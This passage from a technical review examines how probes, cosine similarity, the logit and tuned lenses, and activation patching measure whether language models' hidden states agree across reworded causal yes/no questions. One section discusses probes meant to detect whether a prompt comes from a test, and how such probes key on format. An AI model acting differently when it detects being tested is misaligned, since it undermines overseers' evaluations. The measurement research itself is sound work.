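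Ding and Zhang also tested a CLadder probe on CounterBench, a set of causal questions about things with invented names. This is their closest test to moving from Yu's original view to the placeholder view, although the benchmark changes along with the names. At layer 16 the probe scored 0.506 and 0.606 on two kinds of question. At layer 24 it scored 0.844 and 0.913, not far below the 0.981 and 0.988 of probes fitted on CounterBench itself. Ding and Zhang picked layer 24 after seeing the transfer results, so those figures somewhat overstate how well the probe transfers. Even so, the difference between layers is large, and held-out accuracy on CLadder, which was 0.994 at layer 16 and 0.981 at layer 24, was a poor guide to whether the probe would transfer.

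### How far does the direction turn?

A moderate rotation costs little. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, whose probes for harmful requests kept their ranking in models derived from the original, gives the rule behind the example above. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, and their averages are d′ spreads apart, then

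AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation by an angle θ reduces d′ to d′ cos θ. In one derived model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, the direction had turned by 35.1° and a newly fitted probe scored 0.930. The rule then predicts 0.886 for the old probe, which in fact scored 0.897.

On the four models made by distillation (training on another model's output), the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% the rule predicts, probably because part of the rotation is in directions that the probe ignores. By contrast, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training dataset caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset. These comparisons change the model or the dataset but not the wording of a fixed prompt, so they illustrate the geometry but don't show how far rewording rotates an answer direction.

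Changing the instruction can turn a probe's direction much further. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes for whether a statement is true. One wording contained only the statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Others began with a request to judge whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions fitted with and without such a request were almost perpendicular, but directions from differently worded requests agreed closely.

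Most of this effect seems to come from the end of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues kept the request but removed "Answer:", the direction returned almost to the one for the bare statement. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. A preface of nonsense words followed by the statement and "Answer:" also rotated the direction, though less than a real request did. The cue may make the model prepare a reply at that position, which would change the state there. Renaming the variables in a CLadder question leaves any such cue in place, so the direction probably rotates less between Yu's two views than between these instructions.

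A low cosine between two probes is weak evidence that either would fail on the other's wording. For simple facts, the old probes lost accuracy sharply only in certain layers, although the cosine rule implies that a perpendicular direction is useless. The rule assumes that a probe points straight from one class to the other, and fitted probes need not do so. If "yes" states lie around (2, 2) and "no" states around (−2, −2), a probe that reads only the first coordinate is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, yet both are right 97.7% of the time. Running the transfer and measuring the loss of accuracy is a better test than comparing directions.

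### When the probe has learned the format

Poulis and colleagues also found a case like the last row of the table of failures. Between layers 4 and 10 of 32, a probe fitted on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC of about 1 on new statements of that kind and about 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." It ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. This is probably because the early states record whether a city and a country belong together, and a match makes a plain statement true but a negated one false. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

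An answer probe for causal questions could fail in the same way. If it had learned to associate familiar pairs, such as smoking and cancer, with "yes", it would do well until a story reversed the relation or placeholders replaced the names.

Format can dominate even when a probe looks perfect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that are meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from an ordinary user. Test prompts are usually multiple-choice or structured word problems, and user prompts are usually free text. Devbunova broke this link by having a model rewrite user prompts as benchmark questions, and by using opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts. The figures give the share of prompts that each probe, reading the last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B, classified as a test:

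| Training data | Benchmark test | Informal test | Informal user | User prompt in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was wrong about almost every prompt whose format and origin disagreed. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

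Training on all four kinds of prompt fixed the errors, which Devbunova takes to mean that the probe had learned the underlying concept. This is hard to accept because, in the same paper, neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, although both benchmarks are used to test models for safety. The retrained probe may have learned to recognise the particular datasets it was trained on. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it could score well on held-out prompts either way. The improvement does show that a direction that works across two formats can exist even when a probe fitted on one format misses it. The test of five causal templates did not explore this possibility.

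The largest drop on reworded questions is harder to interpret. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained a probe to tell the copies apart by their hidden states. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.9997 in five models. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on 106 questions that Zolfaghari reworded by swapping words, restructuring sentences or translating them into another language and back. A shift common to all the hidden states can't explain the drop, because such a shift doesn't change AUROC.

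Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the phrasing of the training questions. But the same kind of probe scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU, a benchmark of school and university questions that don't share that phrasing. A direction that works on entirely new questions should also work on paraphrases of old ones, so something besides wording may have changed. The original samples paired each question with an answer, but the description of the paraphrase test mentions only questions. This probe uses the average over all tokens, so if the answers were missing, that average would have lost the part that differed most.

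The label the probe predicts is also very different from the answer itself. Two copies of the model fine-tuned on arbitrary data, with no difference in honesty, were almost as easy to separate (0.99 to 1.00), so the probe may partly detect the fine-tuning itself. The result is a good reason to be wary of near-perfect scores, but it is weak evidence that a model's answer state changes when a question is reworded.

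### What transfer and its failure can establish

If a probe trained on one wording also works on another, that suggests the model represents the label along the same direction in both, provided that the format doesn't reveal the label. Yu's prompt pairs suit this test well because both prompts in a pair have the same format, but Yu reports no yes/no probe. Even a successful probe would still need to be checked against the text, because it could rely on the same surface features as the random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder, which renaming doesn't change.

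A failed transfer establishes much less than a successful one. Ding and Zhang fitted a probe on four of their six controlled families and tested it on the two with matching probabilities. In the family where a causes b directly, the probe was right on 2 of 24 items, while the model answered all 24 correctly. The answer was available in the final state, since the model's reply came from it.

Bakker and Louizos found the same thing across models. Probes fitted on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, but a probe fitted on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.785. Correctness was still readable in that model, but not with the boundary learned from the others.

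Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, draw the general conclusion from a much smaller change of format. They disturbed the hidden states of one sentence in a numbered list of nine and trained probes at a later position to identify which sentence it was. In networks with random weights, frozen probes were right on 20.6% to 28.9% of new lists, compared with 11.1% by chance. When the researchers removed the numbers but kept the sentences, accuracy fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%. As they point out, this doesn't show that the location could no longer be recovered. Removing the numbers also shortened the text and moved every token. Training a probe on the unnumbered lists would have tested this more directly.

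## What do cosine similarity and the logit lens add?

A probe learns its boundary from one wording, so when it fails on another, the problem may be the boundary rather than the hidden state. Cosine similarity and the logit lens avoid this problem because neither has to be trained. Yu computes both at the decision token and interprets higher agreement after paired training as a sign that the two views have become aligned.

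### Two measures that need no training

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For the decision-token states h₀ (original view) and h₁ (placeholder view),

cos(h₀, h₁) = (h₀ · h₁) / (|h₀| |h₁|)

With W for the model's output matrix, the logit lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Yu keeps only the permitted answers and compares the two views item by item:

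lens disagreement = average of |P(yes | original) − P(yes | placeholder)|

A disagreement of 0.155 means that rewording moved the probability of "yes" by 15.5 percentage points on average. At the final layer, the 200 CLadder test items gave these values before and after paired training:

| Model | Cosine, before | Cosine, after | Disagreement, before | Disagreement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
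| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.155 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.173 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.960 | 0.992 | 0.136 | 0.044 |

A rise in cosine similarity from 0.963 to 0.995 is larger than it looks, because the cosine changes slowly with angle when it is near 1. The angle between the two states falls from 15.6° to 5.7°. If both states had length 1, the distance between them, √(2 − 2 cos), would fall from 0.27 to 0.10.

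Cosines this high are consistent with the large distances that Liu and Chu measured between same-meaning prompts. The same formula gives a distance of 70 between two states of length 257 with a cosine of 0.963, which is about the distance they found in the late layers of a Llama model.

The change in cosine also depends on which positions are measured. When Yu averaged over all positions in the prompt, the cosine for Qwen2.5-7B changed by only 0.006, compared with 0.032 at the decision token. Yu attributes the smaller change to the rewording, which replaces only a few tokens. Also, positions before the first replaced name can't use information from later ones, so their states are identical in both views and their cosine is 1 before and after training. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a rise of 0.032 at the last position alone would add 0.0003 to the average. The average is therefore a poor measure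 of change in the state that produces the answer.

### Nearly parallel states, opposite answers

Suppose that a hidden state has two components and that the second is the model's preference for "yes" over "no". The states (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) have a cosine of

(100 − 0.25) / 100.25 = 0.995

which is the value Qwen2.5-7B reached after training. Yet the probability of "yes" is 62% for the first state and 38% for the second, so the answer reverses. The opposite can happen too. The states (10, 0.5) and (−10, 0.5) have a cosine of −0.995 but give the same answer with the same probability.

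In the first pair, the large component contributes 0.9975 to the cosine and the component that decides the answer contributes −0.0025. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds a similar imbalance in real hidden states. It splits the cosine into the contributions of individual dimensions and finds that a small set of "rogue dimensions" dominates the similarity of any two tokens. So a high cosine doesn't show whether two final states agree along the direction that separates "yes" from "no".

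### The part that all states share

The 10 in the example stands for something that most of a model's states have in common. Suppose that each state is the sum of a shared vector m and a part d that is specific to the prompt and perpendicular to m. If two prompts are unrelated and their specific parts are perpendicular to each other, their cosine is

baseline = |m|² / (|m|² + |d|²)

With |m| = 10 and |d| = 3.3, this is 0.90, although the prompts share nothing but m.

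This crowding into a narrow range of directions is called anisotropy. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme example from Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Ten sentences on unrelated topics produced final states with an average cosine of 0.9999, while averages of the same model's token outputs had a cosine of only 0.453. A cosine of 0.99 could therefore be meaningless for some kinds of vector, even if it would be remarkable for others.

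The usual remedy is a baseline from unrelated inputs. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) subtracts the average cosine of randomly chosen words. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, also rescale the result:

corrected cosine = (cosine − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the specific parts of the two states have equal lengths, this formula gives exactly the cosine between them. Park and colleagues, who study questions that mix two languages, estimate the baseline at each layer from random pairs of questions with different answers. They warn that when the baseline is close to 1, as it can be in the lower layers, dividing by the small remainder can exaggerate differences.

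A second check is to divide the length of the average state by the average length of the states, as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) does. A ratio near 1 means the states largely share one direction. In the simple model above, the square of this ratio equals the baseline.

Yu gives no baseline, so the rise from 0.963 to 0.995 has two possible explanations. If the baseline was 0.90 both before and after training, the corrected cosine rose from 0.63 to 0.95, and the two views of each item converged. Alternatively, training only on yes/no questions may have made all decision-token states more alike, regardless of item. If this raised the baseline to about 0.986, the corrected cosine hardly changed. Comparing states from different items, before and after training, would distinguish between these explanations without new runs of the model.

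### How far can the answer move?

Liu and Chu link the distance between two states to the change in the answer. Let g be the gradient of log P(y) for an answer y, meaning the direction in the state along which log P(y) rises fastest, with a length that gives the steepness. If rewording changes the state by a small amount Δh, then

change in log P(y) ≈ g · Δh, and |g · Δh| ≤ |g| |Δh|

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the state moves exactly along the gradient. In the later layers of the Llama model, the gradient shrank but the distance grew faster, so the limit rose. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to be more sensitive to wording, as scored by an existing measure.

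The two-component example shows how loosely this limit constrains the answer. At (10, 0.5), the gradient of log P(yes) is (0, 0.38). Moving from there to (−10, 0.5) covers a distance of 20, so the limit is 7.6, but the answer doesn't change. Moving instead to (10, −0.5) covers a distance of 1, so the limit is 0.38, but log P(yes) falls by 0.50. This exceeds the limit because the formula approximates a curved function with a straight line. Liu and Chu acknowledge that this approximation can introduce errors.

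Distance also depends on spelling. In one Qwen model, typing errors moved the states further than synonyms did, which Liu and Chu attribute to the errors splitting words into different tokens. Replacing "alarm" with X3 also changes the tokens, so Yu's two views are probably some distance apart even where the answer survives.

Liu and Chu also forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer, which made the models less sensitive to wording. They take this as proof that the distance has a causal role. But forcing Δh to zero also removes the part along the gradient, and that part alone could explain the improvement.

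### At the last layer, the lens is the output

At the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's own answer probabilities, so the disagreement in Yu's table measures behaviour. The consistency term in paired training penalises disagreement between these same probabilities. The fall in disagreement from 0.155 to 0.028 shows that the training carried over to new CLadder items, but it isn't independent evidence about what happens inside the model.

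Training without the consistency term still reduced the disagreement to 0.074. This is also unsurprising, since training both views toward the same correct answer brings their outputs together.

Even as a measure of behaviour, lens disagreement averages changes in probability rather than counting changed answers. A move from 0.51 to 0.49 adds only 0.02 but reverses the answer, while a move from 0.95 to 0.65 adds 0.30 without reversing it. The average does limit the share of reversed answers if the model is confident. If the original view always gives its preferred answer a probability of at least 75%, reversing that answer takes a change of at least 0.25, so the share of reversed answers is at most the average disagreement divided by 0.25. That limit is 62% before training and 11% after. Yu derives a similar limit from the KL divergence but doesn't rely on it, because many answers may have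 probabilities close to 50%.

The lens is more informative at intermediate layers, where its result is not yet the output and the consistency term has no direct effect. In Yu's layer-by-layer curves for the Qwen models, most of the increase in agreement, by both measures, occurs in the upper third of the network. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the lens works at those depths.

### Where the measures part from behaviour

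On e-CARE, Yu found that paired training on CLadder brought the final states of the two views closer together, but most of the lexical gap remained:

| Model | Cosine, before | Cosine, after | Gap, before (points) | Gap, after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.904 | 0.923 | 23.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.917 | 0.936 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.902 | 0.924 | 19.5 | 22.0 |

Yu suggests that the remaining gap arises downstream of this alignment. That seems unlikely, because these cosines come from the final layer, and only the normalisation and the output matrix follow, which are the same for both views. More likely, the states converged mainly along directions that don't affect the choice of answer, as in the example with a cosine of 0.995.

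Gemma-2-2B shows the reverse. Its gap on CLadder closed, but its lens disagreement grew to about two and a half times what it was. Yu concludes that Gemma learned the answers without aligning its representations, but greater confidence could produce the same numbers. For example, suppose P(yes) differs by 0.04 between wordings on every item before training. If, after training, nine items in ten agree perfectly and the tenth has a P(yes) of 0.95 in one wording and 0.05 in the other, the average difference rises to 0.09 even though few answers differ. The lexical gap can be zero in either case because gains and losses cancel.

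On Ding and Zhang's anti-commonsense questions, the logit lens was correct in 50.0% to 58.3% of cases, and their probe in at least 96.9%. They infer that the probe detects something the model's output matrix can't yet extract at that depth. This is possible, but the comparison is uneven. The probe may have relied on the format of the question, whereas the lens has to use the fixed difference between the weights for "yes" and "no". A lens that gave one word the higher score on every item would also be correct about 50% of the time, even if it ranked the items perfectly. Reporting the lens's AUROC would show whether this happened.

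### Similar directions with different effects

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether a high cosine similarity between two wordings predicts that they work alike. The study used function vectors, which are directions that, when added to a model's hidden state, make it perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Each vector is the average last-token state after correct examples of the task minus the average after incorrect ones. The study covered six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 12 tasks, each with eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =".

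Nadaf then applied vectors from one template to another and measured how often the model gave the right answer. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variance in this accuracy. The cosine between the two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Every model had thousands of cases with a cosine above 0.80 but an accuracy below 0.40. How well a vector worked on its own template was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

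A smaller study by Nadaf had found that a higher cosine went with worse transfer (a correlation of −0.572), but it covered only three tasks, two of which barely worked, and the relationship disappeared when twelve were tested. The twelve-task result is good evidence that the cosine between two directions is a poor guide to whether they have the same effect, although it doesn't carry over directly to Yu's figures because function vectors are not decision-token states.

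Nadaf's main claim, about the logit lens, is less convincing. When the base Llama model had to name capitals, adding a function vector at layer 4 made it answer correctly in 88.0% of cases. Without the vector, the correct token was among the lens's top ten in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer, and adding the vector raised this to no more than 7.8%. Nadaf concludes that function vectors work through parts of the state that the lens can't decode.

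But the 5.6% comes from layer 32, the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own output and so can't miss an answer the model is about to produce. The two scores probably measure different things. The steering score counts the right answer anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens score counts only one particular token at the first position.

### A lens fitted to each layer

When applied before the last layer, the logit lens ignores what the remaining layers would add to the state. It works well only if those additions are small or don't favor particular tokens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the additions often do favor particular tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities diverged from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the outputs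 of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters diverged by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top choice was often the most recent input token.

Their tuned lens corrects the state before applying the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = lens(A · h + b)

Belrose and colleagues train a separate matrix A and offset b for each layer on ordinary text, so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones. The training uses no correct answers, so the lens is less likely than a probe to learn the task by itself. A tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. If this holds more widely, researchers could use the same lens to compare a model's two views before and after paired training.

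The correction may matter little for yes/no questions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts from BoolQ, a yes/no benchmark, and its results barely changed. This check was exploratory and used a single training run.

A tuned lens predicts the output better, but Barez and colleagues note that it tends to skip intermediate steps of a computation because its training rewards predicting the final result. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a practical consequence in Gemma-2-2B. In four of five kinds of task, the layer where the ordinary lens worked best was also the best layer for steering the model, or close to it. The same was true of the tuned lens in only one. For analogies, its best layer was three layers too early, and steering there had 8% of its best effect.

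A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained correction with an average derivative. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) gives the formula as

Jacobian lens(h) = lens(J · h), where J is the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The derivative measures how a small change in the state at one layer changes the final state. If J leaves the state unchanged, the result is the ordinary logit lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the output as what a state tends to make the model say across many contexts, rather than in a particular one. This is a drawback when comparing two wordings of a single item, because the average may miss an effect specific to that item.

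### Subtracting one wording from the other

Another remedy is to apply the output matrix to the difference between two states. In the earlier example, subtracting (10, −0.5) from (10, 0.5) leaves (0, 1). The large shared component disappears and only the part that decides the answer remains. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, develops this into a method that needs no training:

score difference = W · (h₀ − h₁)

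The highest-scoring tokens are those more strongly associated with the first prompt, and the lowest-scoring are those more strongly associated with the second. In the middle layers of Phi-2, a small language model, the ordinary lens gave words such as "not" and "more" for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". The difference gave "fried" and "delicious" for the first prompt and "grooming" and "Paw" for the second.

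Applying the logit lens to the difference between the two states in each of Yu's pairs would show how rewording shifts the scores for "yes" and "no" at each layer, and which other tokens' scores change. If words about alarms scored highest, that would suggest that much of the difference is story content. Yu's cosine and lens disagreement can't separate a change in story content from a shift in the answer.

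The prompts have to match closely for this to work. Tuomi recommends that both have the same number of tokens and end with the same token. Both of Yu's views end in "Answer (yes or no):", but X3 and the name it replaces may split into different numbers of tokens. Choosing placeholders with as many tokens as the names they replace would fix this.

A word's absence from the top of the logit lens list is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept, because the lens detects only what lines up with the output matrix. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, no food word ranked above 60th at the position of "dog", yet a trained probe identified the hot dog as food with near certainty. The top-ranked words are also unstable. Tuomi compared five Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights, and their top ten words had an average overlap of 0.08. In all five models, though, the difference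 favored the expected side of every contrast, such as future over past. For yes/no questions, the scores of the two answer tokens are therefore safer evidence than the top-ranked words.

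## What happens when the decision-token state is copied from one wording to the other?

Activation patching replaces a hidden state and measures what happens to the answer, so it can show whether the decision-token state affects the choice between "yes" and "no". Probes, cosines and the logit lens can't show this because they only observe the state. Yu ran activation patching on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

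### One patch, step by step

Suppose that a model answers "no" to the alarm question in the original view and "yes" in the placeholder view. The patch has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original view and save the decision-token state at depth 0.8, which in Qwen2.5-7B is about layer 22 of 28.
2. Run the model on the placeholder view up to the same layer.
3. Overwrite the decision-token state there with the saved one, and leave the states at all other positions alone.
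4. Run the remaining layers and compare the scores of "yes" and "no".

If the patched run answers "no", the item counts toward patch agreement.

The earlier positions keep the states that X2 and X3 produced, and attention in the remaining layers can still bring information from them to the decision token:

patched answer = remaining layers (original state at the last position, placeholder states everywhere else)

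The model could therefore return to the placeholder wording in its last few layers and arrive at "yes" again. At depth 0.8 this rarely happened:

| Model | Original view, accuracy | Placeholder view, accuracy | Placeholder view after patch, accuracy | Patch agreement | 95% interval on 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.615 | 0.535 | 0.605 | 0.970 | 0.954 to 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.650 | 0.610 | 0.645 | 0.995 | 0.986 to 1.000 |
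| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.540 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.980 | 0.962 to 0.988 |

All columns but the last come from the 200 CLadder test items. The unpatched accuracies differ slightly from those in Yu's main results, by up to 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B, and the paper doesn't explain why.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the patch raised the number of correct answers from 107 to 121, two short of the original view's 123. The patched view still differed from the original on six items, so it must have been wrong on four that the original got right and right on two that the original got wrong.

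The patch copies wrong answers as readily as right ones, so the rise in accuracy is not evidence of a repair. After paired training, Qwen2.5-7B was slightly more accurate on the placeholder view than on the original, and the same patch lowered its placeholder accuracy from 0.890 to 0.870, exactly its score on the original view. A patch that copies answers can raise accuracy by roughly the lexical gap at most. That gap was only 1.9 points on the larger sample of 1,000 items, so the 7-point gain would probably shrink there as well.

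### How often did the two views already agree?

Judging patch agreement requires knowing how often the two views agreed without a patch, which Yu doesn't report. The significance test gave an estimate of this rate for Qwen2.5-7B. The published standard errors give one for all three models, and the baselines below are derived from them.

For each item, let d be 1 if only the original view is right, −1 if only the placeholder view is right, and 0 otherwise. With just two possible answers, the views disagree exactly when d is not zero. If q is the share of such items and g is the lexical gap, the variance of d is q − g². The standard error of the gap over n items then gives q:

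(standard error)² = (q − g²) / n, so q = n × (standard error)² + g²

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap is 0.080 and its standard error is 0.026:

q = 200 × 0.026² + 0.080² = 0.142

That is 28 items, the same number that the significance test implied. The unpatched views therefore already agreed on about 0.86 of the items, and the patch raised this to 0.97. The same calculation for the other models, and for the larger sample, gives:

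| Model | Unpatched agreement, 200 items (derived) | Unpatched agreement, 1,000 items (derived) | Patch agreement, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.970 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.980 |

These baselines are approximate because the accuracies differed slightly in the patching run. But the 500-item intervals all lie far above them, so the effect is real.

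The baselines also change which model shows the largest effect. Llama's agreement rose by 24 points, more than twice the rise for Qwen2.5-7B, although Yu notes that the patch gives Llama little accuracy lift. Llama's two views disagreed on about 52 items before the patch and on 4 after it, so the patch must have changed at least 48 answers. The number of correct answers rose only from 105 to 106 because gains and losses nearly cancelled.

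The patch removed at least 22 of about 28 disagreements on Qwen2.5-7B and at least 28 of about 29 on Qwen2.5-14B.

The baseline agreement also matters after paired training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reported significance test is consistent with the trained model's two views disagreeing on 16 items before the patch, which is an agreement of 0.92. The patch raised agreement to 1.000, so it changed 16 answers, or 8% of the items. That is fewer than in the untrained model, but more than Yu suggests in writing that the views already agree after training and the patch therefore does almost nothing.

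### States from other items

So far the donor has been the original view of the same item. The copied state could work because it contains the husband, the alarm and the result of the calculation, or only because it favors "no". To find out, one can take the state from a different item. Yu did this on Qwen2.5-7B at depth 0.8, always using original-view states as donors:

| Donor | Agreement with the target item's original answer | Agreement with the donor's answer | Accuracy |
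|---|---|---|---|
| Same item (matched) | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.605 |
| Other item, same answer | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.620 |
| Other item, chosen at random | 0.685 | 0.930 | 0.510 |
| Other item, different answer | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.410 |

A state from another item with the same answer worked as well as the item's own state. The difference between 0.970 and 0.965 is one item in 200, and accuracy was slightly higher with the other item's state. For the alarm question, a "no" state from a question with another story or other percentages would probably have worked just as well. The patch shows that the decision-token state carries a yes/no verdict, but it gives no evidence that the state carries anything specific to the item.

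The patch has the same effect when the copied content comes from the wrong item. This goes against part of Yu's interpretation, which is that the copied state carries the item's content and that item-specific content seems to dominate the difference between the two views. The state may well contain such content, though, since the probe for variable names recovered some of it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), discussing a related setting in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, warn against reading much into a patch that makes a model give the donor's answer. Such a result fits a trivial description, in which some internal state holds the answer and the model returns it. Any model that answers must fit this description at some point before its output. The patch in Qwen2.5-7B also shows that the description already fits quite well with a fifth of the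 layers still to run.

The donors with a different answer provide the strongest evidence that the copied state controls the answer. Before patching, the placeholder view agreed with the original on about 172 items. With these donors it agreed on 35, so they changed at least 137 answers. The matched donor changed at most 34. Accuracy with the different-answer donors fell to 0.410, close to the 0.385 that would result from reversing every answer of the original view.

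### What the random donor measures

A random donor's state is highly informative, because the patched run gave the donor's answer 93% of the time. Its 0.685 agreement with the target item therefore mostly reflects how often two items happen to have the same answer. Yu instead treats 0.685 as the floor for an uninformative state, and the matched patch as a gain of 0.285 over it.

If a share p of the predictions are the more common answer, two random items agree with probability

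p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.80 this is 0.68, almost exactly the observed figure. This baseline is also derived, and it assumes that patching always copies the donor's answer. The other two rows allow for imperfect copying. If a random donor shares the target's answer in a proportion s of cases, then

0.965 s + 0.175 (1 − s) = 0.685

which gives s = 0.65 and p = 0.77. Either way, the model gave the same word to nearly four items in five.

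The random-donor agreement of 0.685 is too low a baseline. It is below the unpatched agreement of 0.86 because a random donor overwrites many answers that already matched. The matched donor raises agreement by about 0.11 over no patch.

The model's preference for one word also affects the last row of the table. An item with the common answer needs a donor with the rare one, so nearly four in five of these donors had the rare answer. The 0.825 therefore mainly measures how well the rare answer transfers. The common answer might transfer better if the remaining layers also bias the output toward it, and separate results for each answer would show whether it does.

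Other recent work uses similar controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) counts an effect as evidence for the proposed circuit only if the matched donor outperforms a donor with the same rule but different tokens. The closest equivalent on CLadder is the other item with the same answer, which the matched donor doesn't meaningfully outperform. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) reports a similar result on a puzzle task, where one fixed donor state recovered 55% of 31 items and using each item's own state recovered 61%.

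If the copied state held item-specific content, an item's own state should restore the effect better than another item's state. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) found this pattern when copying states at three positions. An item's own states restored nearly all of the lost effect or more in each of five models, while states from other items made things worse on average. A yes/no benchmark can hardly show such a contrast, because so many items share the same right answer. Questions with many possible answers, such as one that asks for the value 0.645 itself, would make a better test.

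### Which prompts, which metric, which place?

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows that details of the method can change the conclusion of a patching study. Zhang and Nanda usually copy activations from a run on a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, into a run on a corrupted version of that prompt. In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary".

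Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the vectors of the key words, and replacing those words with similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". When they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as replacement did. On the name task, restoring one group of attention heads fully recovered the preference for the right name after replacement (1.04 of its original size), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they recommend replacement.

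Yu's placeholders are a kind of replacement, which is a strength of the design, but they are less natural than a second landmark. A sentence about "X2 that don't set the X3" is probably rare in training data. The original view also isn't a clean prompt in the usual sense, since the model answers only 61.5% of those items correctly.

The choice of prompts also limits what a patch can reveal, because a patch traces only what differs between them (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the parts of a model that process the person, but not those that produce a country in either case. The two views of a CLadder item share their percentages and their question, so a matched patch can't locate any processing of the numbers that works the same way in both.

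Zhang and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two answer scores rather than the probability of one answer. On the name task, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 under the corrupted prompt, so a component that works against the right name could lower that probability by at most 0.03. The probability metric missed one such component that the score difference detected.

Patch agreement is cruder than either, because it records only which answer scores higher. The score difference z_yes − z_no would show how far each donor moves the answer, and it would also be a finer test for item content. If the matched donor reproduced how strongly the original view favored "no" on that item, and other "no" donors didn't, the state would carry more than the yes-or-no answer.

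A graded metric can mislead in the other direction. Wu and colleagues give the example of a patch that lowers an answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. This halves the model's preference, measured as a score difference, without changing its answer. Reporting both kinds of metric would avoid both mistakes.

The location of the patch matters because a late state contains the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone repairs the answer because its restored value already reflects what the head did, even though the head is just as necessary. Similarly, a patch at layer 22 carries over whatever the first 22 layers gathered at the decision token from the original prompt.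 The patch therefore doesn't show that the model works out its answer at that layer or position.

### Enough to change the answer, but necessary?

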